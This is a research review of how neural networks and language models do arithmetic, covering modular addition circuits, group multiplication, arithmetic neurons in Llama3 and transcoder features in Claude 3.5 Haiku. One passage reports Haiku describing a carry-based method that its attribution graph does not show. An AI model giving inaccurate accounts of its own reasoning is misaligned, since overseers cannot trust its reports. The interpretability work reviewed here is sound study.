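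Zhong and colleagues looked for this weakness by mapping the logit of the correct answer, with a+b on one axis and a−b on the other. In the network with constant attention, the logit was roughly the same across each row of constant a−b. When they removed all but one circle from this network's embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a−b. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like reasonable support for the Clock.

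"The Clock and the Pizza" defines two measures for classifying networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logit for c responds to the same small change in the embeddings of a and b. Each response is described by a gradient, a vector of sensitivities, and the measure is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over many choices of a, b and c. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients are identical. The Clock multiplies the embeddings, so its sensitivity to one number depends on the other. The network with constant attention scored 99.37%, and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.36%.

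Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct logit depends on a−b:

q = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same a−b) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

Distance irrelevance is 0 if the difference between the numbers completely determines the correct logit, and close to 1 if the difference has almost no bearing on it. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. An exact Clock would have no score, because all its correct logits are equal and the formula would divide zero by zero. A high value therefore reflects the remaining irregularities in a real network and is weak evidence for the Clock. Zhong and colleagues accordingly treated low distance irrelevance as the sign of a Pizza, and used high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

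Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention grew, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Some appeared to combine the two. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other embeddings formed lines or complicated curves, which they left for later work.

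### A common scheme

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one scheme. They modeled it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

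A periodic neuron can pick out an exact coset if its period divides the modulus. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 has a period of 6, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60. This doesn't work with modulus 67, which is prime. There the wave's value after k steps of 6 is cos(2πk/67), so it is 1 at 0, slightly lower at 6 and lower again at 12. McCracken and colleagues call an unbroken run of numbers in such steps an approximate coset. They propose that each frequency narrows the answer down to approximate cosets, and that several frequencies together leave only one answer.

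They also proved how many frequencies this takes. For a modulus n, randomly chosen frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than a fraction δ of its own logit over every wrong answer, with probability at least ρ, if their number m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2−2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of n = 113, a lead of 10% and a probability of one half, four frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times as large needs only six. This slow growth matches their experiments and the handful of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

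McCracken and colleagues tested the scheme on multilayer perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers. In a wide range of settings, they could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. The first layers needed only one wave for each operand, while later transformer layers also needed waves in a+b. With modulus 66, all the designs learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than other frequencies, as the scheme predicts.

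This is good evidence that the networks share their building blocks, but it doesn't make the Clock and the Pizza the same computation. The definition of an approximate coset is loose because it allows a run of any length. The wave of frequency 11 in the example is positive at 33 of the 67 numbers. Any neuron whose input is a single wave will therefore be active on an approximate coset. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain at a more detailed level of description. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later described the idea geometrically. Pairs of angles form a torus and answers form a circle, and the researchers hypothesise that every design approximates the same map from the torus to the circle through different intermediate steps.

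Two networks with the same design can end up with different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this to a kind of lottery during training, in which several frequencies compete within each neuron. Which one comes to dominate depends on how strong each frequency was at the start and how well its phases were aligned. The finished network combines its neurons' outputs by something like a majority vote to produce the answer.

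### Square waves

All these accounts describe smooth waves, but Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found weights close to square waves in most neurons of a multilayer perceptron with 256 ReLU neurons, trained on addition modulo 97. Every number has its own input weight to each neuron in this design, so a neuron's two sets of weights are effectively its tuning curves, and together with a small bias they determine its whole map. In most neurons, nearly all the weights were at one of two levels, with intermediate values only near the changes of sign.

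If the weights for both numbers are either +A or −A, their sum can only be 2A, 0 or −2A. The active region is a grid of rectangles where both weights are positive, rather than the diamonds that two cosines produce. A good fit to a cosine does not rule out square-wave weights, because a cosine explains 81% of the variation in a perfect square wave.

As in earlier accounts, the phase of a neuron's output weights was almost exactly the sum of the phases of its two sets of input weights. Swaroop tested the square-wave shape and this phase rule by building networks from ideal waves. With 256 ReLU neurons and random phases, square input waves and cosine output waves gave 98.5% accuracy, compared with 97.9% when both were cosines. When neurons squared their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, using cosines for both did better at most widths. This may explain why earlier work with squaring neurons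 found smooth waves.

Swaroop also extracted the frequency and phases of each neuron in trained networks and replaced all the weights with ideal waves. In the ordinary network, accuracy stayed above 99.9% with either wave shape, so the test could not distinguish between them. The evidence for square waves in that network comes from the weights themselves.

The result was more striking in networks trained with 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. Their accuracy on pairs outside the training data was 0.4%, which is below chance. It rose to 95.8% after Swaroop replaced their input weights with square waves and their output weights with cosines. These waves kept all three phases of each neuron from the trained network, so the phases needed for the right answer were already there. A network can therefore have periodic neurons with the correct phase relation and still get almost every new sum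 wrong.

This agrees with the timing Nanda and colleagues had seen in ordinary grokking. In their network, the trigonometric circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance improved afterwards, as the network lost the weights it had used for memorising.

### Group multiplication: one body of evidence read in two ways

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations in which any two combine to make a third and each can be undone. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the order of the operations matters. A network that learns to combine two rearrangements has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so complete maps are still easy to make.

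Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve any such task with an algorithm they called group composition via representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For modular addition, the irreducible representations (those that cannot be split into smaller ones) are mostly rotations of a circle, one for each frequency, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm. In general, the network would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them to get the matrix for ab, and multiply that by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. The trace of the result, the sum of its diagonal entries, is largest when c is ab.

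Chughtai and colleagues' evidence from S5 looked strong. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The sign representation is +1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 by 4 matrices. Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign representation, 119 belonged to the standard representation, and 2 were always off. The researchers could recover the matrix for ab from the activations almost perfectly. When they removed the standard matrix for ab, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, whereas removing the parts for a and b alone had no effect.

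Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S5 and came to a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's input from each operand took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements in S5 by where they send a particular object gives five cosets of 24.

Suppose a neuron is to test whether ab, meaning b followed by a, sends position j to position i. This happens exactly when b sends j to the position that a sends to i. The five positions have the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the neuron's input is the value of the position that a sends to i minus the value of the position to which b sends j. The input is zero exactly when these positions are the same, which means that ab sends j to i. An active neuron after the ReLU therefore rules out that ab sends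 j to i. Neurons for all 25 combinations of i and j are enough to identify ab.

Sorting the rearrangements on the grid by these positions divides the neuron's map into 25 uniform blocks, ten of which are active. In any other order, the same map could look like noise, as with the modular multiplication maps in *The Discrete-Log Clock*.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits a coset explanation just as well. In S5, the results of the 25 tests, written as 1s and 0s, form a 5 by 5 matrix that describes ab, and a change of coordinates gives the standard 4 by 4 matrix. Anyone who looks for the matrix of ab will therefore find it, even if the network never multiplied two matrices. The logits fit both explanations too, because the trace for the standard representation equals the number of positions where ab and c agree, minus one. The trace is 4 for the correct answer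 and at most 2 for any other, and a network that only counts agreements would produce the same pattern.

Some results did seem to favour the coset account. Stander and colleagues averaged the results of their interventions over 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one operand's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%, as they would expect if the neurons worked by cancellation. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes a neuron active whenever its two inputs fail to cancel, the loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They saw no reason to expect this under the representation account.

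Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups had seen real properties of the neurons. The standard representation can be drawn as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement shuffles these vectors among themselves. Projecting the five vectors onto a single direction gives the five values that a neuron uses in the cancellation. The neuron then takes fixed values on cosets and also belongs to one representation. Wu and colleagues proved that a set of input weights with both properties must have this form. The earlier accounts did not fully describe how the neurons fit together. In the new account, a complete circuit has a neuron for each pair of vectors and uses the same projection direction for all of them.

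This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues had earlier seen networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The standard representation needs five vectors and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly and calculates how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is greater than this possible difference, the real network must be right. Running all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but a good account should allow a shorter proof.

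Wu and colleagues applied the programs to 100 networks trained on S5. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time a full check takes. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and in many of these they found specific departures from the account, such as missing neurons or inconsistent projection directions. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. This shows how much the coset account left unspecified, but it doesn't refute the account, since a cleverer translation into a proof might guarantee more.

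Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The success of the original interventions was therefore weaker evidence for cosets than it seemed, although their failure could have counted against the account.

Later work has used both descriptions. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn cosets or approximate cosets, although they did not test groups between the cyclic ones and the full sets of rearrangements. They treat the representation account as refuted, which is too strong because every network Wu and colleagues examined had both properties. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a theory of how two-layer networks learn representations when the training data include every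 pair of group elements.

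## Maps of individual neurons in pretrained language models

Nobody can sweep a pretrained language model over every input. Llama3-8B also has about 14,000 neurons in each layer, too many for anyone to look at every map, so researchers have to find the neurons that matter for a task before they map them. Nikankin and colleagues did this for arithmetic in October 2024, and later studies of arithmetic neurons have mostly either borrowed their method or questioned their conclusion. They concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, rather than with a general algorithm or by recalling memorised answers. In their account, many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and together they give the right answer the highest score.

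Mapping neurons directly avoids the reconstruction error of a transcoder, but it is only practical if a task depends on fairly few neurons. There is some evidence that tasks outside arithmetic do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

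### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, which drops the remainder. The models differ greatly in how well they calculate:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
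| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two weaker models' division scores are misleading because the answer to half of the division prompts is 0. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B.

For each operator, the researchers took 100 prompts that the model answered correctly and patched its attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time with activations from another prompt. If r is the right answer (158 for "226-68=") and r′ is the answer to the other prompt (38 for "21+17="), the effect of a patch is

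effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* is the same probability after it. Both terms are relative changes, so a rise in P(r′) from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as 99. A few prompts with tiny probabilities could dominate such an average, but the most important components stayed the same when the researchers used logits instead.

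Just six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed only 20. Three heads served all four operators, with one copying the first number, one the operator and one the second number.

Before this copying, the first MLP block adds information to each number separately. About 1% of its neurons were enough for the task. Each depends on only one token, so a tuning curve fully describes its response to the numbers in the sweep. One neuron responded to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. The later neurons therefore receive information about each number's size and last digit.

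To check that they had found the right components, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activation of every other component with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They then divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, and rescaled the result so that the whole model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. This score, called faithfulness, averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a circuit that ranks the right answer a close second on many prompts gets them wrong but still scores close to 1.

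For each operator, the 200 neurons with the largest patching effects in each of the 16 middle and late layers (3,200 in total) were enough for high faithfulness. The four sets differ, so the researchers treated each operator as having its own circuit. On average, two circuits share about 70% of their neurons, which is 54% of all the neurons that appear in at least one of them.

### Matching a map to a rule

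Many of the 3,200 maps had patterns that the researchers could recognise by eye. They sorted these patterns into five types of rule:

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number is in an interval | The result is from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number leaves a given remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Some digits are fixed | An operand has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
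| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | a − b where a = b |
| Several results (division only) | The answer is one of two to four numbers | The result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

A program then tested every neuron against every rule. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, which responds to subtractions with results from 150 to 180, shows how this works:

1. Map the neuron's activation over the subtraction prompts. With operands from 0 to 300 and no negative answers, there are 45,451 of them.
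2. Make a second map from the neuron's output weights for the correct answers. All cells with the same difference get the same value.
3. Multiply the two maps cell by cell to get the neuron's direct contribution to each right answer.
4. List the prompts that satisfy the proposed rule. By calculation, 4,216 pairs have a difference from 150 to 180.
5. Take the same number of cells, 4,216, with the highest values in the product map.
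6. Count the prompts on both lists and divide by 4,216. The neuron gets the label if the result is at least 0.6, so at least 2,530 of its strongest cells must lie in the band.

The program skips steps 2 and 3 for rules about an operand, because neurons that respond to one operand often don't promote answers directly. For example, neuron 1463 in layer 17 has labels for both operands leaving remainder 2 when divided by 5. Nine of the ten number tokens it promotes most end in 2, but two such operands always have a sum ending in 4 or 9. Presumably, later layers use its output for something other than the answer itself. By contrast, neuron 9208 in layer 31 responds to sums of roughly 240 to 270, and the tokens it promotes most are 254, 255, 253 and 256.

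These two neurons also fit the order suggested by the parallelogram constraint, in which neurons respond to single operands in an earlier layer and to the sum in a later one. The order is not strict, since one of the published subtraction neurons is in layer 16, the first layer searched, and already responds to a digit pattern in the result. The constraint doesn't rule this out because Llama's neurons are gated.

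The program gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the remaining maps, although those neurons also affected the answers.

### Ablations, errors and training

A label describes only when a neuron responds, so Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the labelled neurons produce the answers. For each rule, they set all the neurons with that label to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that satisfied the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on the prompts that satisfied the rule, and by less on the others. For a typical rule, the model still got about two thirds of the relevant prompts right without any of the neurons labelled with that rule.

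The researchers give two reasons for this. Each prompt satisfies many rules, so other neurons still promote the answer. Some neurons also have low recall, meaning they stay inactive on many prompts that satisfy their rule. A neuron for "the first operand is even" might respond to most such prompts but not to "226-68=".

In another test, they started from the prompt instead of the rule. For each prompt, they listed the rules that its operands and answer satisfy, and ablated the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose labels didn't apply to the prompt. This is the study's best evidence that the maps are informative about the computation, because the labels predicted which neurons the model would need for a particular prompt.

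The error analysis is less conclusive. The researchers compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics was not the cause. Those neurons added slightly less in total to the logit of the right answer, which the researchers took as the main reason for the errors. But the model gets a prompt wrong when another number has a higher logit, and the comparison measured only what the neurons added to the right answer's logit.

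They also followed the heuristics through the training of Pythia-6.9B, examining its published checkpoints at intervals of 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their labels to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. They saw no sign of one mechanism replacing another, as happens in grokking when a network stops relying on memorised answers.

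This part of the study rests on limited evidence. Pythia gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and the ablations used only prompts that it answered correctly. The researchers started at step 23,000 because that was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, so a different mechanism could have formed and disappeared before then.

### How much depends on the labels

The 91% figure depends on the threshold and the list of rules as well as the model. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose a threshold of 0.6 by checking matches by hand and balancing false labels against missed ones.

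The same threshold is strict for some rules and lenient for others. The band from 150 to 180 covers 9% of the subtraction prompts, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.09. The rule "the sum is even" covers half of the addition prompts, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5.

A neuron can also pass with the wrong rule. Feucht and colleagues' neuron for even sums of two even numbers is one example. Suppose such a neuron is equally active on all pairs of even numbers and inactive on all other pairs, with ties broken at random. It would score about 0.67 on "the sum is even", because all of its active cells satisfy the rule and so do a third of the cells chosen at random to break ties. It would therefore get the label, although it never responds to a pair of odd numbers such as 3+5.

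A wrong label like this one can lower a neuron's measured recall. In the ablation experiments, 3+5 would count as a prompt that this neuron should help with, so its failure to activate would look like an unreliable heuristic, even though the neuron follows its own rule perfectly. The published results don't show how much of the low recall comes from erratic neurons and how much from inexact labels. This matters because the researchers partly attribute the model's mistakes to heuristics that fail to apply when they should.

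Having so many rules also makes matches easier. There are 83 remainder rules for each number, or 249 for the two operands and the result, plus hundreds of ranges and digit patterns. In division, the program builds the "several results" rule from the answers the neuron promotes most, so the rule is partly fitted to the neuron it is supposed to test. Many neurons get more than one label. A multiplication neuron in layer 30 has separate labels for the first operand, the second operand and the result being multiples of 13, which may be one pattern counted three times.

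Far fewer neurons match when the list of rules is shorter. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the 320 neurons with the largest effect on addition in Llama3-8B. It kept the threshold of 0.6 but used only 30 rules, one for each possible units, tens or hundreds digit of the sum. Only 66 neurons got a label. Yet setting all 320 to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons had no effect. A linear classifier could also predict each digit of the sum from the 320 neurons' activations with over 90% accuracy. Most of these neurons therefore carried information about the digits without having a map that matched any one digit.

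The labels also depend on how the problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports that, on average, only 30.6% of the neurons that Llama3-8B uses for problems written in symbols, words and code got exactly the same types of label in all three forms, although the labels overlapped much more than they would by chance.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories and that the model may use others. One alternative is to choose the candidate explanations before looking at any neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for a different task, comparing quantities. It derives the correct rule and several possible heuristics from the task, then measures how well each predicts the model's answers and its behaviour under intervention. This compares the correct rule directly with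 the heuristics, which a search for patterns in neuron maps does not do.

The result of the ablation by prompt stands despite these problems. Inexact labels would normally weaken the effect, and it was still large. The study is therefore good evidence that a small share of neurons does most of the computation and that many of them respond to simple numerical patterns.

Calling the neurons a "bag" also implies that they are an unordered collection rather than parts of an algorithm. Maps of single neurons are weak evidence for that. In the small networks trained on modular addition, every neuron also followed a simple rule, and researchers found the trigonometric computation only when they examined how the neurons' outputs combined. Periodic accounts of addition in large models involve a similar claim about how the parts fit together.

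Nikankin and colleagues also argue that an algorithm would work on every prompt, while Llama3-8B makes mistakes. But a model that carries out an algorithm using noisy components could also make mistakes.

### Separate circuits for separate digits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that a model solves 347+231 by computing 7+1, 4+3 and 3+2 in parallel, with a different group of neurons for each digit position. This would be surprising in Llama3, which receives 347 as one token rather than as separate digits.

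They gave each model 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, all chosen so that no digit needed a carry or a borrow. For each place, they grouped the prompts by their pair of digits. For example, 347+231 and 217+651 both have 7 and 1 in the units place. They then calculated a Fisher score for every neuron:

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of prompts with digit pair c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and μ is the overall mean. The score is high if the neuron's activation changes with the digits in that place and hardly changes with anything else. Neurons that score above a threshold form the circuit for that place.

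The digit pair explains a share F/(1+F) of a neuron's variation. For addition in Llama3-8B, the best thresholds for F were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds, so the tens circuit could include a neuron even if the tens digits explained only a third of its variation. With thresholds this low, the circuits together include an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each relevant layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues kept. Baeumel and colleagues report less than 2% overlap between the circuits, but that figure is for thresholds of 0.7 and above, higher than those they used for units and tens.

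To test the circuits, they replaced one circuit's activations with those from another prompt. Swapping the units circuit of 347+231=578 for that of 261+512=773 should produce 573, with only the last digit changed. They tried this on 200 pairs of prompts in layers 15 to 24, and reported the best of seven thresholds for each circuit. These are the results for addition in Llama3-8B when the second operand differed between the prompts:

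| Circuit swapped | Change in probability of the original answer | Change in probability of the intended answer | Prompts where the model gave the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | −78.9 points | +30.9 points | 51% |
| Tens | −57.3 points | +22.8 points | 33% |
| Hundreds | −77.0 points | +45.6 points | 68.5% |

The intended answer gained much more than any other mixture of the two answers' digits, which is good evidence that the groups are specific to a digit's place. But the swaps also moved 25 to 30 points of probability, by subtraction, to answers that were not a mixture of the two. The units swap also made it 10.6 points more likely that both the units and tens digits would change.

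OLMo 2 7B, another open model that represents three-digit numbers as single tokens, gave the intended answer for 44% to 54% of additions. Llama3-70B did so for only 15% to 33.5% of additions and 7.5% to 20.5% of subtractions.

Gemma 2 9B writes its answers one digit at a time, so at the equals sign it has to produce only the hundreds digit. There the researchers found a very large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that shrank after a few layers, and no units circuit. This means the three parallel circuits appear only in models that must produce the whole answer at once.

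Carries are the main gap in this account. Of the 100 pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, and Baeumel and colleagues excluded all of these when they identified the circuits. They later replaced the units circuit of 347+231=578 with that of 347+415=762, where 7+5 makes 12. If the units circuit handled its own carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose most. They conclude that a separate mechanism, which they did not identify, probably handles carries.

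### Whether the two accounts conflict

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits. They took the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for each digit place in each layer, and plotted each neuron's average activation on a 10 by 10 grid of digit pairs. Many of the maps looked like known heuristics, and the neurons were usually in the expected circuit. For example, a neuron that responded to even results was in the units circuit, and one that responded to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. Under this reading, a rule such as "the result leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5" is a coarse sensitivity to the last digit.

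The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and they selected neurons with high Fisher scores, which already depend mostly on one digit place, so a match was more likely. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues mapped could not belong to a circuit that handles one digit place independently. For example, some respond to results between 150 and 180, which depends on the hundreds and tens digits together, and others respond to results divisible by 8, which depends on all three digits.

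The large difference in size between the circuits is easier to explain. Patching selects neurons that change the answer, while the Fisher score selects neurons whose activation varies with a digit, so most of the 60.3% could have no influence on the answer. Du and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They ranked their 320 neurons by how much each contributed to the classifier's reading of a particular digit. To change a last digit from 6 to 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums ending in 7. This worked 81.4% of the time across all pairs of last digits and 68.1% of the time for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit, it worked only 39.0% of the time, even with 100 neurons.

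A few neurons, chosen for their effect on the answer, can therefore control individual digits. This supports the view that the two studies largely describe the same mechanism at different scales. Single neurons respond to rough numerical patterns, and groups of them determine particular digits. This control over digits also counts against the idea of an entirely unordered bag.

However, the control works better for some digits than others. Changing a last digit of 0 to 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it to 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. Changes to neighbouring digits were generally easier. This would make sense if the neurons represented nearby digits similarly, but ten independent detectors would not explain it.

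The real difference between the accounts could be in how they explain carries. If each digit place has its own independent circuit, the model needs another step to pass a carry from one place to the next. A small network can learn such a step. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a model trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, represented the carry explicitly at those spaces. According to the paper, this doesn't conflict with the findings on large models, because their training data never required them to learn a systematic carry.

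Neurons that respond to the size of the whole result might make that step unnecessary. A neuron for sums from 760 to 790 would be active on 347+415 because the total is 762, and it would promote 762 over 752 without a separate signal for the carry. A few neurons for such ranges, combined with neurons for the last digit, would be enough to determine the answer. Baeumel and colleagues could not have seen this because they found their circuits using sums without carries, where the operands' digits in each place already determine the answer's digit in that place.

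## Maps of features learned by transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues found features for the approximate size of a sum and for its last digit when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the same circuit in a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The features have very clear maps, but they belong to a cross-layer transcoder that imitates Haiku's MLP blocks, and Haiku may not compute the sum in the same way.

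### Two paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues began with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt in which each link shows how much one feature contributes to another. They removed the features with little influence on the answer, grouped similar ones by hand, and used operand plots to work out what they respond to at the equals sign. They sorted the features into three types, each with versions for last digits and for approximate size:

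| Type | Last-digit path | Size path | Shape on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | One number ends in 9 | One number is near 57 | Stripes parallel to an axis |
| Lookup-table | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | Grid of points, or a patch |
| Sum | The sum ends in 5 | The sum is near 92 | Thin diagonals, or a diagonal band |

The links run down each column. Features active on the input numbers supply their last digits and approximate sizes to the add features. The add features activate the lookup-table features, which activate the sum features. Ameisen and colleagues also split the size path into a rougher path and a more precise one. The size labels give only the middle of a fuzzy range, so 59 activates a feature for numbers near 57, and a sum of 95 activates one for sums near 92.

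The paths meet at a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer. On the grid, this feature would cover the 96 pairs that add up to 95 and the four that add up to 195. Only those four, a short line in one corner, would distinguish it from a feature for a sum of exactly 95.

If the size path represented only that one number is in the 30s and the other in the 50s, both 85 and 95 would remain possible, and choosing between them would mean deciding whether to carry. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 avoid this problem because their ranges don't follow the boundaries between tens. If the model estimates each number to within 2, its estimate of the sum is within 4, which is precise enough to distinguish 85 from 95.

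When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36+59 and then asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Yet the graph for this longer prompt contained the same add, lookup-table and sum features as before. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku has no insight into how it adds. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a different process. The graph is good evidence that Haiku's description is at least incomplete, but it can't rule out a carry, because the transcoder leaves part of Haiku's computation unexplained.

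### Testing the paths

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in Haiku itself. They multiplied each feature's activation by −1, so that the feature subtracted from the MLP outputs what it normally adds. This is twice as large a change as ablation, which only removes the contribution. They often needed changes this strong to affect a model's answers, and they suspect the reason is that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

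| Features reversed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6", on the first number | 98 |
| "Ends in 9", on the second number | 91 |
| Lookup-table features for 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of 5 |
| "The sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider band |

Reversing the features for either last digit suppressed the rest of the last-digit path, including the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active. Reversing the features for the numbers' approximate size produced the opposite pattern. The answers 98 and 91 are also consistent with two separate paths, since both have the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

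The last digits of Haiku's answers are only weak evidence about what the last-digit path does when part of it is missing. One possible explanation is that Haiku adds the remaining last digit to itself. Without the 6, it would then add 9 to 9, as in 39+59, and answer 98, which it did. Without the 9, it would add 6 to 6, as in 36+56, and answer 92, but it answered 91. Two random last digits would include at least one match with these predictions 19% of the time, and Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take such numerology too seriously.

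The changes in the answer are more informative than the changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed, so a feature's direct effect on a later feature followed almost automatically from the transcoder's weights. Such an experiment can reveal an error in a chain of several links or in a predicted effect on the output, but hardly in a direct link in the graph. They therefore treat effects on the output as the most important check. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes it less likely that they fitted the labels to the results.

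However, each intervention changed a whole group of features, and the researchers typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The results support the division into two paths, but they don't test the map of any individual feature.

### A graph for all 10,000 sums

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. A joint report by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares it to an "execution trace", the record of a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but it doesn't directly show how the model computes x+y in general.

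Ameisen and colleagues therefore also examined links that don't depend on the prompt. If feature s is in an earlier layer than feature t, the direct link between them is

weight = (sum of s's output vectors for the layers before t) · (t's input vector)

The weight is large if s writes to the residual stream in the direction that t reads. But with millions of features sharing the residual stream, many pairs have large weights by accident. These weights have no effect if the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference, and for most topics it makes the links hard to interpret.

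Addition is easier because a sweep shows which features matter. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 features in their smaller, 18-layer model. The rule would remove a feature that responds only to 36+59, so the graph leaves out individually memorised sums.

Most of the remaining links made sense given the maps of the two features they connect. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Because the maps come from activations and the links from weights, their agreement is good evidence that the labels describe the transcoder correctly.

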